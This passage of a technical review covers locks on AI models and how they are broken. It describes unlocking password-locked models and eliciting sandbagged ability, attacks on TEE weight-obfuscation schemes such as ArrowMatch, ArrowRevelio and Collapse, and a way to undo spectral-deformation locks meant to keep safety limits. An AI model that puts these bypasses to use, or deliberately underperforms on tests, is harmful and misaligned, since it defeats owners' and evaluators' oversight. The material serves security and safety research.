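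| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Correct answers | Near the full level, after a few hundred demonstrations |

Apparently the locked models only needed to be shown which of two behaviours to use. One example can do that, though it can't teach a model to program. On every task except MMLU, 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU required more because each demonstration is a single choice among a few options, which is less informative than a whole program and easier to memorise.

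Unlocking also spread from one subject to others. Demonstrations in one branch of mathematics restored the model's ability in the other branches, and in a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped unlock the other. Using a separate password for each subject didn't prevent this, which is a problem for anyone who wants to sell abilities separately. Even fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks.

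### Where recovery was less reliable

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the unlocked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their full level, however many demonstrations they saw. Recovery on program faults may have been incomplete for a similar reason. The reference explanations were correct, but the locked model probably couldn't imitate them well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used samples from the strong model itself, recovery was always nearly complete. An outsider wouldn't have those samples, but a customer with the key could collect them.

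They also considered an attacker who has no demonstrations but can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The attacker lets the locked model try many problems, then trains it on its successes. One version ran for 50 rounds, each producing 640 attempts and keeping the best 64. This recovered most of the ability at programming and at explaining faults. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a model so poor at mathematics that there were hardly any successes to learn from. When the locked model produced random text, there were no successes to train on.

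Making a locked model fail as badly as possible, for example by refusing everything as Su and colleagues' model does, would defeat trial and error. But it probably wouldn't stop someone who can write a few good answers or get them from another model. Hiding an ability this way may work best when no available person or model can demonstrate it, which is true of few fine-tuned commercial models.

One reason for caution in applying these results to theft is that locking by fine-tuning may be superficial, as Greenblatt and colleagues note. They therefore also trained very small models, with 18 million weights, to be locked from the start. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, and half of the 32 functions did nothing without the password. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but the total was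 still small.

The second reason is that the original models were public, so a thief could have given the same few demonstrations to DeepSeek 7B itself. The main results show that the lock failed, but they don't separate the public model's skill from the skill added by private fine-tuning.

### Results on newer models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports positive results from training-based methods on models fine-tuned from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of Greenblatt and colleagues' models. (Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test.) The paper warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals of their own. This caveat is important for safety testing, but it doesn't reassure the owner of a lock, whose model is the kind that may be easier to unlock.

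In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden ability without any training. They compared the activity of a model's attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) when it answered honestly and when a prompt gave it a reason to answer wrongly. They then switched off a small share of the heads, those whose connections had weakened most. In four models of 20 to 70 billion weights, this restored more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen heads, though the gain varied widely by model. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

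They also applied the idea to password-locked Mistral models, where fine-tuning recovered less capability than simple prompting methods did, and less evenly. So fine-tuning isn't always the best way to unlock a model, but an attacker who can do it with prompts needs even less effort. Their own method may be harder for a thief to use, because it needs examples of the model performing well, which a locked model does only with the key.

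### Why the ability is still there

The case against input keys as protection for a leaked file has three steps:

1. The full ability is in the weights.
2. Training has hidden it behind a condition, the presence of the key.
3. Further training can remove the condition for much less than it would cost to teach the ability again.

The first claim is close to certain. The instruction "with oil pastel" is 15 characters long and contains no knowledge of dog breeds, and the image editor is public, so everything else the authorised user needs must be in the file. Greenblatt and colleagues' results support the third claim for language models of moderate size. There is less direct evidence for image locks, because Gao and colleagues' two attacks search for the key and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on very few pictures.

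Some designs seem to escape the second step. Gao and colleagues argue that their model has no hidden skill with ordinary pictures to uncover, because it learned from a completely different kind. That is only partly true, since they started from networks that others had trained on ordinary photographs. The argument is stronger for the scrambled-pixel design if, as the post describes it, the model is trained only on scrambled images. But a model that classifies 34 percent of plain images correctly has evidently learned something that carries over to them. Larger blocks reduced this to about 16 percent but lowered accuracy for authorised users by more than 8 percentage points. The weights would also remain a useful starting point for fine-tuning, and an attacker could try to work out the scrambling.

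Sutton and colleagues' lock involves no training, so the second step doesn't literally describe it, but the substance of that step still applies. The model keeps its ability, and for a classifier with 1,000 classes, an attacker could train just the 1,000 disruptive constants at the end of the network and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

*LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) separates the lock from the ability more cleanly. Its add-on puts disruptive noise into the network by default and cancels it when the input carries a 32-bit credential. The add-on reads each bit from one of 32 numbers in the first layer by multiplying the number by 64, dropping the fraction and checking whether the result is odd. A value of 0.42 gives 26, so the bit is 0. If the user alters the picture slightly so that the value becomes 0.43, the result is 27 and the bit is 1. An ordinary picture has about a 1 in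 4.3 billion chance of matching all 32 bits by accident.

This key is far harder to guess than "with oil pastel". But Pei and colleagues assume that an attacker can only send queries to a device whose software protects the model's weights and memory. Someone with the complete file could delete the noise, making the key's length irrelevant.

A lock could avoid the second step if the file lacked something large or difficult to relearn. K-OTG's secret transforms might meet this condition if the owner kept them out of the file, but they would then need a safe place to run, and the phrase in the prompt would no longer be the main protection. If the transforms come with the model, an attacker can read them.

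### Shared and leaked keys

Input keys are more useful when the attacker doesn't have the weights. In Su and colleagues' scenario, a company fine-tunes a model on another firm's platform, and a thief gets the API key but not the wake phrase. Because the company can't put its own password check on the platform's servers, a check inside the model gives it protection it would otherwise lack. The thief can't remove the lock by fine-tuning unless the stolen API key also allows fine-tuning.

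The phrase still has to be hard to guess, but Su and colleagues build it from the model's name, which customers may know. They do this so that anyone who uses a leaked phrase has to name the owner, which they think would prevent a thief from running a rival service. But a reseller's software can add the phrase to every request without the reseller's customers ever seeing it.

A wake phrase is sent with every request, so it may end up in server logs or an app's source code, and people who type it may remember it. Giving each user a different phrase would help trace a leak but can weaken the lock. When Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject its own password, the models did better without a password and worse with one, particularly where the subjects were hard to tell apart.

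Replacing a leaked key normally means training again. An owner using ModelLock would have to choose a new instruction, re-edit the training pictures and fine-tune a new model.

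## Locks whose key stays in trusted hardware

A customer who holds the key to a lock can leak it. Some owners therefore want customers to run the model on their own machines without having the key. The key would stay in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the customer's machine, and the files outside the TEE would be useless on their own.

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements for such a lock. A model copied from the device's storage should be unusable, and the owner should be able to authorise each request separately. The protection should hold while the model is running and hardly slow it down.

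Running the entire model inside a TEE would meet all of these conditions except speed. Most TEEs are part of the main processor and can't use the GPU, and Li and colleagues put the slowdown at about 50 times. Many also have too little memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives typical limits of 16 to 64 MB for TrustZone, the TEE in many phone chips, and 128 MB for the first version of SGX, Intel's equivalent. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3,500 MB even at four bits per weight. Newer server TEEs have gigabytes of memory but are still slow. Some GPUs now have TEEs, but mature support is mostly limited to recent Nvidia server chips (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*).

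Researchers have therefore tried to split the work between the TEE and an ordinary GPU, whose memory the customer can read. The TEE disguises the weights with a secret transformation and stores them on the GPU. The GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE corrects the results. This approach, called weight obfuscation, went through several rounds of new designs and attacks between 2024 and 2026.

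### A shuffled layer

Most of a language model's weights are in its linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs X by a matrix of weights W. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows*, a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, estimate that these multiplications make up about 66 percent of the model's operations. In a split design, the GPU gets a disguised matrix W̃ and computes XW̃. The TEE then applies a recovery step R, for which

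R(XW̃) = XW

The simplest disguise is to shuffle the columns of W. Take a layer with two inputs and three scores:

cat = 2x₁ + 1x₂

dog = 0x₁ + 3x₂

bird = 1x₁ − 1x₂

The three columns of W are (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, −1). Suppose a photo of a dog produces the inputs (1, 2), and the owner has reordered the columns as dog, bird, cat.

| Weights in use | First score (cat) | Second score (dog) | Third score (bird) | Answer |
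|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 4 | 6 | −1 | dog |
| Shuffled, without the key | 6 | −1 | 4 | cat |
| Shuffled, order restored by the TEE | 4 | 6 | −1 | dog |

Three columns have only six possible orders, so an attacker could try them all. For a layer with 4,096 columns, the number of possible orders is about 13,000 digits long. Designers like this method because the TEE can restore the order without doing any arithmetic.

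A stronger disguise is easy to find, but undoing it takes too much computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a random number to every weight, so that the GPU sees W + N. This hides W very well, but for a layer input X, the TEE must then subtract XN from the result. Computing XN takes as much work as computing XW, so the owner might as well run the layer in the TEE. A practical scheme needs a disguise with enough structure for the TEE to undo it with little computation, and the attacks exploit that structure.

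### TransLinkGuard and the direction of a column

TransLinkGuard gives every transformer layer, one of the repeated blocks that make up a language model, its own secret shuffle π. The GPU holds πᵀW, in which the rows are out of order, and the layer works only if its input x arrives in the matching order, xπ:

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

The two shuffles cancel because ππᵀ is the identity matrix. Between layers, the TEE puts the numbers into the order that the next layer uses. It adds random noise as it does this, so that an observer can't work out the order by comparing the TEE's inputs with its outputs.

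Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can read everything on the GPU and has less than 1 percent of the training data. This attacker copies the exposed weights into a new model and trains it. They report that the copied weights gave the attacker hardly any advantage over someone who couldn't see them.

Wang, Dong and colleagues made much better use of those weights. They assume that the owner made the private model by fine-tuning a public one, and that the attacker can identify and download the public model. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction in which a column of weights points. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, the average distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original was 0.0006. The second-closest public column was 0.80 away. Shuffling changes only the order of the columns and scaling changes only their length, so an attacker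 can match each disguised column to its original.

In the example, suppose the public model's columns are (1.9, 1.1) for cat, (0.1, 2.9) for dog and (1, −0.9) for bird. The owner has shuffled the private columns and halved the dog column, from (0, 3) to (0, 1.5). The cosine of the angle between two columns is 1 if they point the same way. The disguised column's cosine is 0.999 with the public dog column, 0.50 with cat and −0.67 with bird, so it is almost certainly the dog column.

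Wang, Dong and colleagues call this attack ArrowMatch. They tested it on five schemes, including TransLinkGuard, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights, and recovered more than 99 percent of the column order in the tests where they reported that figure. They then corrected the lengths using a small amount of training data. Against TransLinkGuard on BERT, the copy scored 91.74 percent at judging the sentiment of film reviews. An attacker with the undisguised weights got 91.86 percent, and one with no access to the private weights got 55.28 percent. Training directly from the disguised weights, as in the earlier tests, gave 50.92 percent, about the same as guessing. The earlier tests showed that the disguised weights are a bad starting point for training, but not that the disguise is hard to remove.

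### ArrowCloak's shared mask

The same paper proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which turns the columns as well as shuffling them. The owner forms a secret vector v by adding up the private columns in random proportions. Each column wᵢ then becomes

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column. Finally, the owner shuffles the columns.

In the example, let v be the sum of the three private columns, (3, 3). With p = 1 and q = 2, the dog column (0, 3) becomes (6, 9). Its cosine is now 0.85 with the public dog column and 0.90 with the public cat column, so ArrowMatch would wrongly pick the cat column. For the photo with inputs (1, 2), the GPU returns 1 × 6 + 2 × 9 = 24. The TEE computes the product of the inputs and v, which is 9, and subtracts it twice to get the correct score of 6. It computes that product only once per layer for each input, regardless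 of the number of columns.

ArrowCloak added a moderate delay. On a computer with SGX, the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds entirely inside the TEE and 4.3 seconds with a split that left the weights undisguised. ArrowMatch was also much less effective against ArrowCloak. On average, its copies scored only 10 percent higher than those of an attacker without the private weights, compared with 65 percent higher against the best of the earlier schemes.

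Wang, Dong and colleagues supported ArrowCloak with an argument from cryptography as well. Learning with Errors (LWE) is a problem in which the attacker sees a random matrix A and a list of numbers b, and has to find the secret s in

b = As + e (mod q)

Here e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means that numbers wrap around after reaching q, like hours on a clock. Without the errors, this is ordinary school algebra. With them, cryptographers believe it to be extremely hard, and many lattice-based systems depend on that belief. Wang, Dong and colleagues pointed out that ArrowCloak's weights fit an equation of similar shape:

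W_pre = W_obf · H⁻¹ + (W_pre − W_vic)

W_pre denotes the public weights, W_vic the private weights, W_obf the disguised weights, and H the whole secret transformation. The change made by fine-tuning takes the place of the errors in the learning with errors (LWE) problem. The paper concluded that finding H is as hard as solving LWE.

### Why the appeal to LWE fails

Liu and colleagues found several faults in this argument, and the first is enough to defeat it. To prove that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, one has to show that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could be used to solve LWE. Rewriting ArrowCloak's equation in the form of LWE would show at most the reverse, that a method for solving LWE also breaks ArrowCloak. Easy problems can take the same form. For example, 6 = 2s + 0 looks like LWE with an error of zero, and its solution is s = 3.

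The argument's conversion to whole numbers is also wrong. LWE uses whole numbers, so the argument multiplies every matrix by the same large factor and rounds the results. But this multiplies a product of two matrices by the factor twice. For example, multiplying each number in 0.15 = 0.3 × 0.5 by 10 gives 1.5 on the left and 3 × 5 = 15 on the right, so the equation no longer holds.

LWE also needs A to be uniformly random and the errors to be independent of it. In ArrowCloak, A and the errors both depend on the same private weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues had checked that the changes from fine-tuning follow a bell curve and are large enough, but this does not establish independence. Liu and colleagues found the bell curve in all 73 protected layers of a BERT model but in only 1 of 48 layers of an image model. When they built an image model whose changes did follow a bell curve, they still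 recovered 99.9 percent of its column order.

Liu and colleagues credit a July 2026 preprint, *MOSAIC* by Chiang and colleagues, with a separate criticism of the same argument. *MOSAIC* shows that replacing the fine-tuning changes with fresh random noise gives outputs that an observer can tell apart from the real ones. This undermines the proof but doesn't recover any weights. A scheme with a faulty proof may still be hard to break, so Liu and colleagues looked for a weakness in ArrowCloak itself.

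### ArrowRevelio

The mask's weakness is that every column gets a different multiple of the same vector, v. This makes v an unusually strong shared direction across the whole matrix, and standard statistical methods can estimate it from the disguised weights alone. Ignoring that direction removes the mask and loses very little information, since a BERT column with 768 numbers still has 767 other independent directions. In those directions, the private columns look like their public originals again, so the attacker can match them as before.

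This should be easier in larger layers. Liu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the weights, that the strength of the rest of the matrix relative to the mask shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of columns. In the three models where they measured it, their estimate of the mask's direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

They call the attack ArrowRevelio. It needs no training data and no queries to the protected model, and on BERT it took 11.5 seconds.

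| Model and task | Column order recovered | Owner's model | Recovered model | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 100 classes of photo | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, sentiment | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, sentiment | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The two models' quality figures are accuracies, except in the last row, where they measure how well the models' outlines overlap with the correct ones. Liu and colleagues also recovered two fine-tuned image generators. The copies produced the same main subject as the originals, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed.

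The obvious repair is to use several mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT and found that the attacker could still recover nearly all of the column order, but recovered the weights less accurately as the number of directions grew. With 64 directions, the attacker's copy agreed with the owner's model on 95.5 percent of inputs. With 256 it agreed on 74.4 percent, and with 512 on 48.1 percent, which is no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers.

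But the TEE has to correct for every direction. With r directions, the correction for each matrix takes r × (inputs + outputs) multiplications, while running the matrix inside the TEE takes inputs × outputs. Over the 72 protected matrices in BERT, the correction takes r/512 times as many multiplications as running the matrices in the TEE. The mask that reduced the attacker to guessing therefore requires as much arithmetic in the TEE as using no GPU at all. With a mask that required half as much, the attacker's copy still agreed with the original about three times out of four.

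### Noise used more than once

Saini and colleagues published an attack in February 2026 that targets the random noise hiding TransLinkGuard's shuffle and doesn't need a public model. Adding fresh noise m to a message is a one-time pad, which is perfectly secure as long as nobody reuses the noise. The TEE later has to subtract the effect of the noise, mW, which is slow to compute. For one matrix in LLaMA-3 8B, the computation involves 224 MB of weights and takes more than 70 milliseconds. Over 32 layers, that adds more than two seconds per token.

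Designers can avoid this work by storing a few noise vectors together with their effects and mixing them in new random proportions each time. With ten stored vectors, the TEE needs 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer. On a server with SGX, the first token arrived after 3.6 seconds, compared with 187 seconds with fresh noise.

The mixtures vary in only ten directions out of thousands, although they look random. Suppose there is just one stored vector, (1, 2), so the noise added to a pair of numbers (a, b) is always a multiple of it. Then 2a − b is the same with or without noise. For (5, 3) it is 7. Adding 4 × (1, 2) gives (9, 11), and 2 × 9 − 11 is also 7. Someone who learns which directions the noise uses can therefore look only at quantities it doesn't affect.

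Saini and colleagues recovered the secret shuffle of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about 6.2 minutes, using 14,346 queries to the TEE. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a 405-billion-weight model took about 101 minutes. Storing more noise vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer. The reconstructed LLaMA model scored 82.34 percent on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

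These results come from a simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard. Li and colleagues describe a mask that the TEE uses only once, but Saini and colleagues assume an owner would have to reuse noise to make the design fast enough for a large model. Their timings make that assumption plausible, but the attack doesn't apply to a version with fresh noise.

The attacker also has to feed chosen numbers into the TEE in place of the GPU's real results, whereas most of the other papers assume a customer who watches but follows the rules. A TEE that checks the GPU's work might notice the substitution, but Saini and colleagues also showed how to get around the checks in two published designs, Soter and TSQP. Both designs mix tests built from a small stored set into the GPU's work, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with the rest of the GPU's work.

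### Collapse

By September 2026 there were enough schemes for Zhou and colleagues to ask what they had in common. They showed that the disguises in seven of them are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few scattered weights, as NNSplitter does. L adds a mask with only a few directions, like ArrowCloak's v. D rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them. The same formula still describes the result if these steps are repeated or reordered, so an owner can't get a new kind of protection by adding more of them. For example, scaling columns and then shuffling them has the same effect as shuffling them first and then scaling by the same factors in their new order.

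Whatever the choice of S, L, D and Π, each disguised column still comes from a single original column and keeps most of its direction. Zhou and colleagues' Collapse attack exploits this weakness. Several schemes change their keys regularly so that whatever an attacker has learned goes out of date. Frequent changes can make these schemes weaker, because the underlying weights stay the same and each change gives the attacker another view of them. By comparing at least four views, Collapse can match corresponding columns and remove the changing masks.

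In the last stage, the attacker uses the public base model to restore the columns' original order and estimate their lengths, then fine-tunes the result on at most 1 percent of the training data. Zhou and colleagues tested five of the schemes and the full formula on BERT, an image model and two Qwen language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The attacker's copies averaged 90.0 to 90.6 percent accuracy across the six disguises. An attacker with the undisguised weights averaged 91.1 percent, and one who fine-tuned the public model on the same small dataset averaged 62.5 percent.

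The figure of 62.5 percent is probably too low. On the sentiment task, 1 percent of the data is about 670 labelled sentences, and BERT trained on them scored 58.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With well-chosen training settings, BERT can usually score above 80 percent from that many examples, so a competent attacker may gain less from the disguised weights than these averages suggest. The schemes are still insecure, because Zhou and colleagues also checked the parts they recovered against the true ones. In three runs on BERT, the column order matched perfectly and the other parts almost perfectly.

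### What the attacks mean for a model trained from scratch

Most of these attacks depend on a public relative of the private model.

| Attack | What the disguise leaves visible | Public base model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch (2025) | The direction of each column | Needed | Less than 1% of the training data |
| Reused noise (February 2026) | The few directions that the noise can take | Not needed | Chosen inputs to the TEE, and a TEE that reuses noise |
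| ArrowRevelio (August 2026) | A mask direction shared by all columns | Needed | None |
| Collapse (September 2026) | Weights that stay the same when keys change | Needed only in the last stage | Several key changes, and up to 1% of the training data |

The attack needs a closely related model. When Liu and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 using an independently trained GPT-2, they matched only 0.09 percent of the columns, and the resulting model performed close to chance. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that simple disguises such as shuffling may be enough for a model trained from scratch, because there is no public original to compare it with.

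That may be right, but there is little evidence for it. The GPT-2 test shows that one method fails without the right base, and someone might find another that works without it. The attack on reused noise already works on any model. Without a base, the first two stages of Collapse would still remove the changing masks, leaving the attacker with columns in an unknown order, of unknown length and with a few wrong entries. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone could turn these columns into a working model. Also, if the owner of a model trained from scratch releases an early version, or one leaks, that version could serve as the base for an attack on later ones.

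### The extended scheme

Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise aimed at the weakness they found. It blends columns in pairs, so that no exposed column comes from a single original, and does the same to the rows. The blending matrices are mostly zeros, which limits the TEE's work. For one block of BERT, their prototype took 903 milliseconds with the new scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU accounted for only about 5 or 6 milliseconds in both cases, while data transfer and work inside the TEE took nearly all the rest. At that speed, BERT's 12 blocks would need almost 11 seconds for one input, so the prototype is far from a usable product.

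Against the new scheme, Collapse averaged 62.2 percent accuracy, about the same as fine-tuning the public model, but the results varied widely. On one image task, the attacker scored 53.4 percent with the disguised file and 68.4 percent without it. On sentiment analysis with the smaller Qwen model, the file seemed to help, with accuracy of 66.9 percent compared with 51.2 percent without it.

Zhou and colleagues say that they ran the existing attack without adapting it, and they don't claim general security. ArrowCloak had similar support when it was new, since it had resisted the attack it was designed to resist, but it was broken about a year later. An attacker who knows that the columns in Zhou and colleagues' scheme are blended in pairs may be able to look for the pairs. An older scheme, GroupCover, also blends columns, but it groups them by similarity, and Zhou and colleagues suspect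 that the public weights could help an attacker guess the groups. Their own scheme doesn't choose pairs by similarity, so it may hold up better, but nobody has published a serious attempt to break it.

### Confidential GPUs and attested key release

The alternative is to protect the processor, so that the weights don't have to be disguised. Nvidia's server GPUs, starting with the H100, have a confidential mode that stops the machine's operator from reading the GPU's memory and encrypts data sent between the GPU and a TEE on the main processor. The slowdown is usually small for large language models, because most of the time is spent on computation inside the GPU.

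The owner still has to get the weights into this hardware without showing them to the customer. The usual method is attested key release:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file.
2. When the TEE starts, the processor computes a hash, a short code that identifies exactly which software is running in it.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to the chip. The GPU provides a similar signed statement. These statements are called attestations.
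4. The owner's server checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and that the software is a version the owner has approved, such as one with no function for exporting weights.
5. The server then sends the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can read, and the TEE decrypts the weights internally.

Unlike ordinary encryption, keeping the key in trusted hardware hides the weights while the model runs. It also restores some of the control an API gives the owner. The key server can refuse keys to a customer who has stopped paying or to a type of chip with a known fault, and the approved software can count requests and stop at a limit. To let the owner cut off a trusted execution environment (TEE) that already has the key, the software must periodically ask for permission again.

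Even perfect hardware wouldn't stop customers from training another model on the model's answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues accept this and define success as leaving the attacker no better off than a user of an API. The customer could still be better off than an API user in one respect, because the owner no longer sees the queries.

Real hardware also has flaws, but the papers on weight obfuscation all assume that the TEE keeps its secrets, and so does AdaLoc when it stores its key in one. Zhou and colleagues list several attacks that get weights by other means. DeepSteal extracted them by disturbing the computer's memory, and Hermes read the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Encrypting that traffic, as confidential GPUs do, should help against attacks like Hermes.

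Physical access is harder to defend against. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that a device placed between a server's processor and its memory, using less than $1,000 of equipment, could extract the keys that Intel's TEEs use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can claim to be running approved software in a genuine TEE while running any software outside one, and the owner's server would then send them the decryption key. The paper also showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable when the hardware is in a guarded data centre run by a company the owner trusts, but it is a serious gap when the hardware belongs to the customer, whom the lock is meant to stop and who needs to succeed only once.

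### Keys built into the chip

Some designs put the key in the AI chip itself. In LLA, a 2025 proposal for "logic-locked" accelerators, the owner alters selected neurons so that they produce extreme values and ruin the output. A small circuit in an authorised chip uses a stored key to correct these values. The LLA paper reports that a 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1 percent to the computation, far less than the TEE designs above. It also reports that the lock resists attacks that search for the key by comparing outputs with those of a working chip.

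An attacker who has the altered weights may not need the key. They could try to repair or retrain the affected neurons, as with any lock that damages part of a network. Resistance to key searches doesn't show how hard that would be. The owner also depends on customers buying the right chips. If all of these chips hold the same key, extracting it from one unlocks the model for everyone. If each chip has its own key, the owner has to prepare a separate file for each one.

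Locks can also use traits that a chip already has. Yang and colleagues propose deriving an image model's key from manufacturing differences between chips. The chip would be very hard to copy, but in their design it only supplies an input to a complete model, so an attacker who finds another input that works doesn't need the chip.

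## Locks on fine-tuning and on single abilities

Researchers use the word "lock" for three different protections. Sutton and colleagues mean a change that makes a model unusable without a secret trigger, and most of the locks described so far are of this kind. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a change that lets anyone use the model but makes fine-tuning it expensive. A third kind of lock disables one ability, such as programming, and leaves the rest alone.

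| What the lock restricts | What someone with a leaked file can do at once | What still costs them something |
|---|---|---|
| All use | Little or nothing | Finding the key, or retraining the model to work without it |
| Fine-tuning | Everything the model can do | Adapting it to a new task |
| One ability | Everything else, and sometimes the locked ability too | Restoring that ability, if the lock is in the weights |

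A lock on fine-tuning suits an owner who wants to publish a model but worries that others will train away its safety limits or build a rival product on it. Sakamoto and colleagues measure such a lock by how much it multiplies the attacker's costs. If f is the original model and g the locked one, then for any task T and target performance p,

C_T(g → p) ≥ κ · C_T(f → p)

C_T is the fewest GPU hours needed to reach p by any method, counting failed trial runs. A κ of 10 means that adapting the locked model takes at least ten times as many GPU hours. The locked model must also be nearly as good as the original at everything else. The attacker knows how the lock works but lacks the resources to train or distil a comparable model.

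### Stretching the weights

*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) proposes making training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further and also shows how to defeat it.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, so it turns an input of 1 into an output of 2. To lock it, the owner replaces the weight with 2,000 and adds a layer that multiplies by 0.001, which keeps the output at 2. An attacker who wants an output of 3 then trains the model to reduce half the squared error. In the original model, a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 moves the weight from 2 to 2.1, so the output moves toward 3. In the locked model, even a learning rate of 0.001 moves the added weight from 0.001 to about 2, and the output jumps to about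 4,000. A much smaller learning rate would prevent this, but the billions of other weights in a real network would then hardly move.

In a full-size model, the owner picks a few layers and multiplies their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its inputs. The owner then adds a layer after each one to cancel the change. This process uses no key and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

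Rosati and colleagues tested the lock on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other researchers had removed knowledge of dangerous biology. Without the lock, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on a biology test above 60 percent within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. When the lock multiplied 25 singular values in each of five layers by 10,000, training broke down in every run at all five learning rates, and accuracy stayed around 20 percent, no better than guessing. Training with Muon, a newer method, was more resistant to the lock but also broke down in every run once the multiplier reached 100,000.

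A smaller multiplier can help the attacker. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, training on harmful instructions reached an average score of 67 percent after about 33 steps, although at least one of the three runs broke down. Without the lock, training took 293 steps to reach 62 percent.

None of this stops an attacker who looks at the file. In the example, they can multiply 0.001 by 2,000 to recover the original weight. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that hiding the added layers wouldn't be enough. An attacker can split a stretched layer into k layers, each stretched only by the k-th root of the original amount. With four layers, a multiplier of 10,000 becomes 10 in each. The model grows only in proportion to k. They demonstrated this on one layer of Llama and recommend the method for preventing accidental misuse, not for stopping determined attackers.

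The 2025 paper suggests that the law could help protect these locks, as it does copy protection on films and games. Such laws can make it illegal to break even a weak lock, which might deter an established company but probably not an anonymous downloader.

Spectral deformation rewrites a model without changing what it computes, and a secret rewriting can serve as a key. *Secret Coordinates*, an MIT course report by Choi, studies a model whose owner has mixed its internal features by a secret rotation. An authorised user can use the key to undo the rotation, adjust individual features efficiently, and reapply the rotation. In a simple linear model with d features, someone who makes the same kind of adjustment without the key captures on average only 2/(d + 2) of the intended change, or 0.2 percent when d is 1,000. But the rotation doesn't increase the adapter size needed to make the change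 with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small adapters. Choi finds that a large enough adapter gets around the lock, and says the lock doesn't protect against full fine-tuning or distillation.

### A secret choice of which weights to train

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a key, but the owner must build in the lock during the original training. After a short warm-up, the owner selects the 70 percent of weights with the largest gradients and trains only those. The other 30 percent keep their random starting values, though the model still uses them to compute its answers. The owner publishes all the weights but keeps secret the list of trained ones, called the mask. At one bit per weight, the mask for a model with 1.1 billion weights takes up about 138 megabytes.

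An authorised user fine-tunes only the trained weights, while someone without the mask also changes the random weights that the rest of the network has learned to work around. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 1.1 billion weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning without the mask.

| Task | Normally trained model | Model trained with a mask | Share of the normal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
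| Sentiment (SST-2) | 50.7% to 83.1% | 50.8% to 76.0% | 78% |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 36.8% to 86.5% | 38.7% to 78.2% | 80% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 36.8% to 71.2% | 32.8% to 59.5% | 78% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 50.6% to 79.4% | 50.7% to 63.8% | 45% |

On three of these tasks, the attacker still got nearly four-fifths of the normal improvement. The lock worked better on two others, where fine-tuning made the model worse. Using the mask helped, but Wang, Li and colleagues say it only partly made up for the damage.

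The models were also barely trained. The stated settings imply about 164 million tokens, or one for every seven weights, and many of the scores before fine-tuning are close to chance. Such scores can't show whether the method preserves a good model's quality, as Sakamoto and colleagues also point out.

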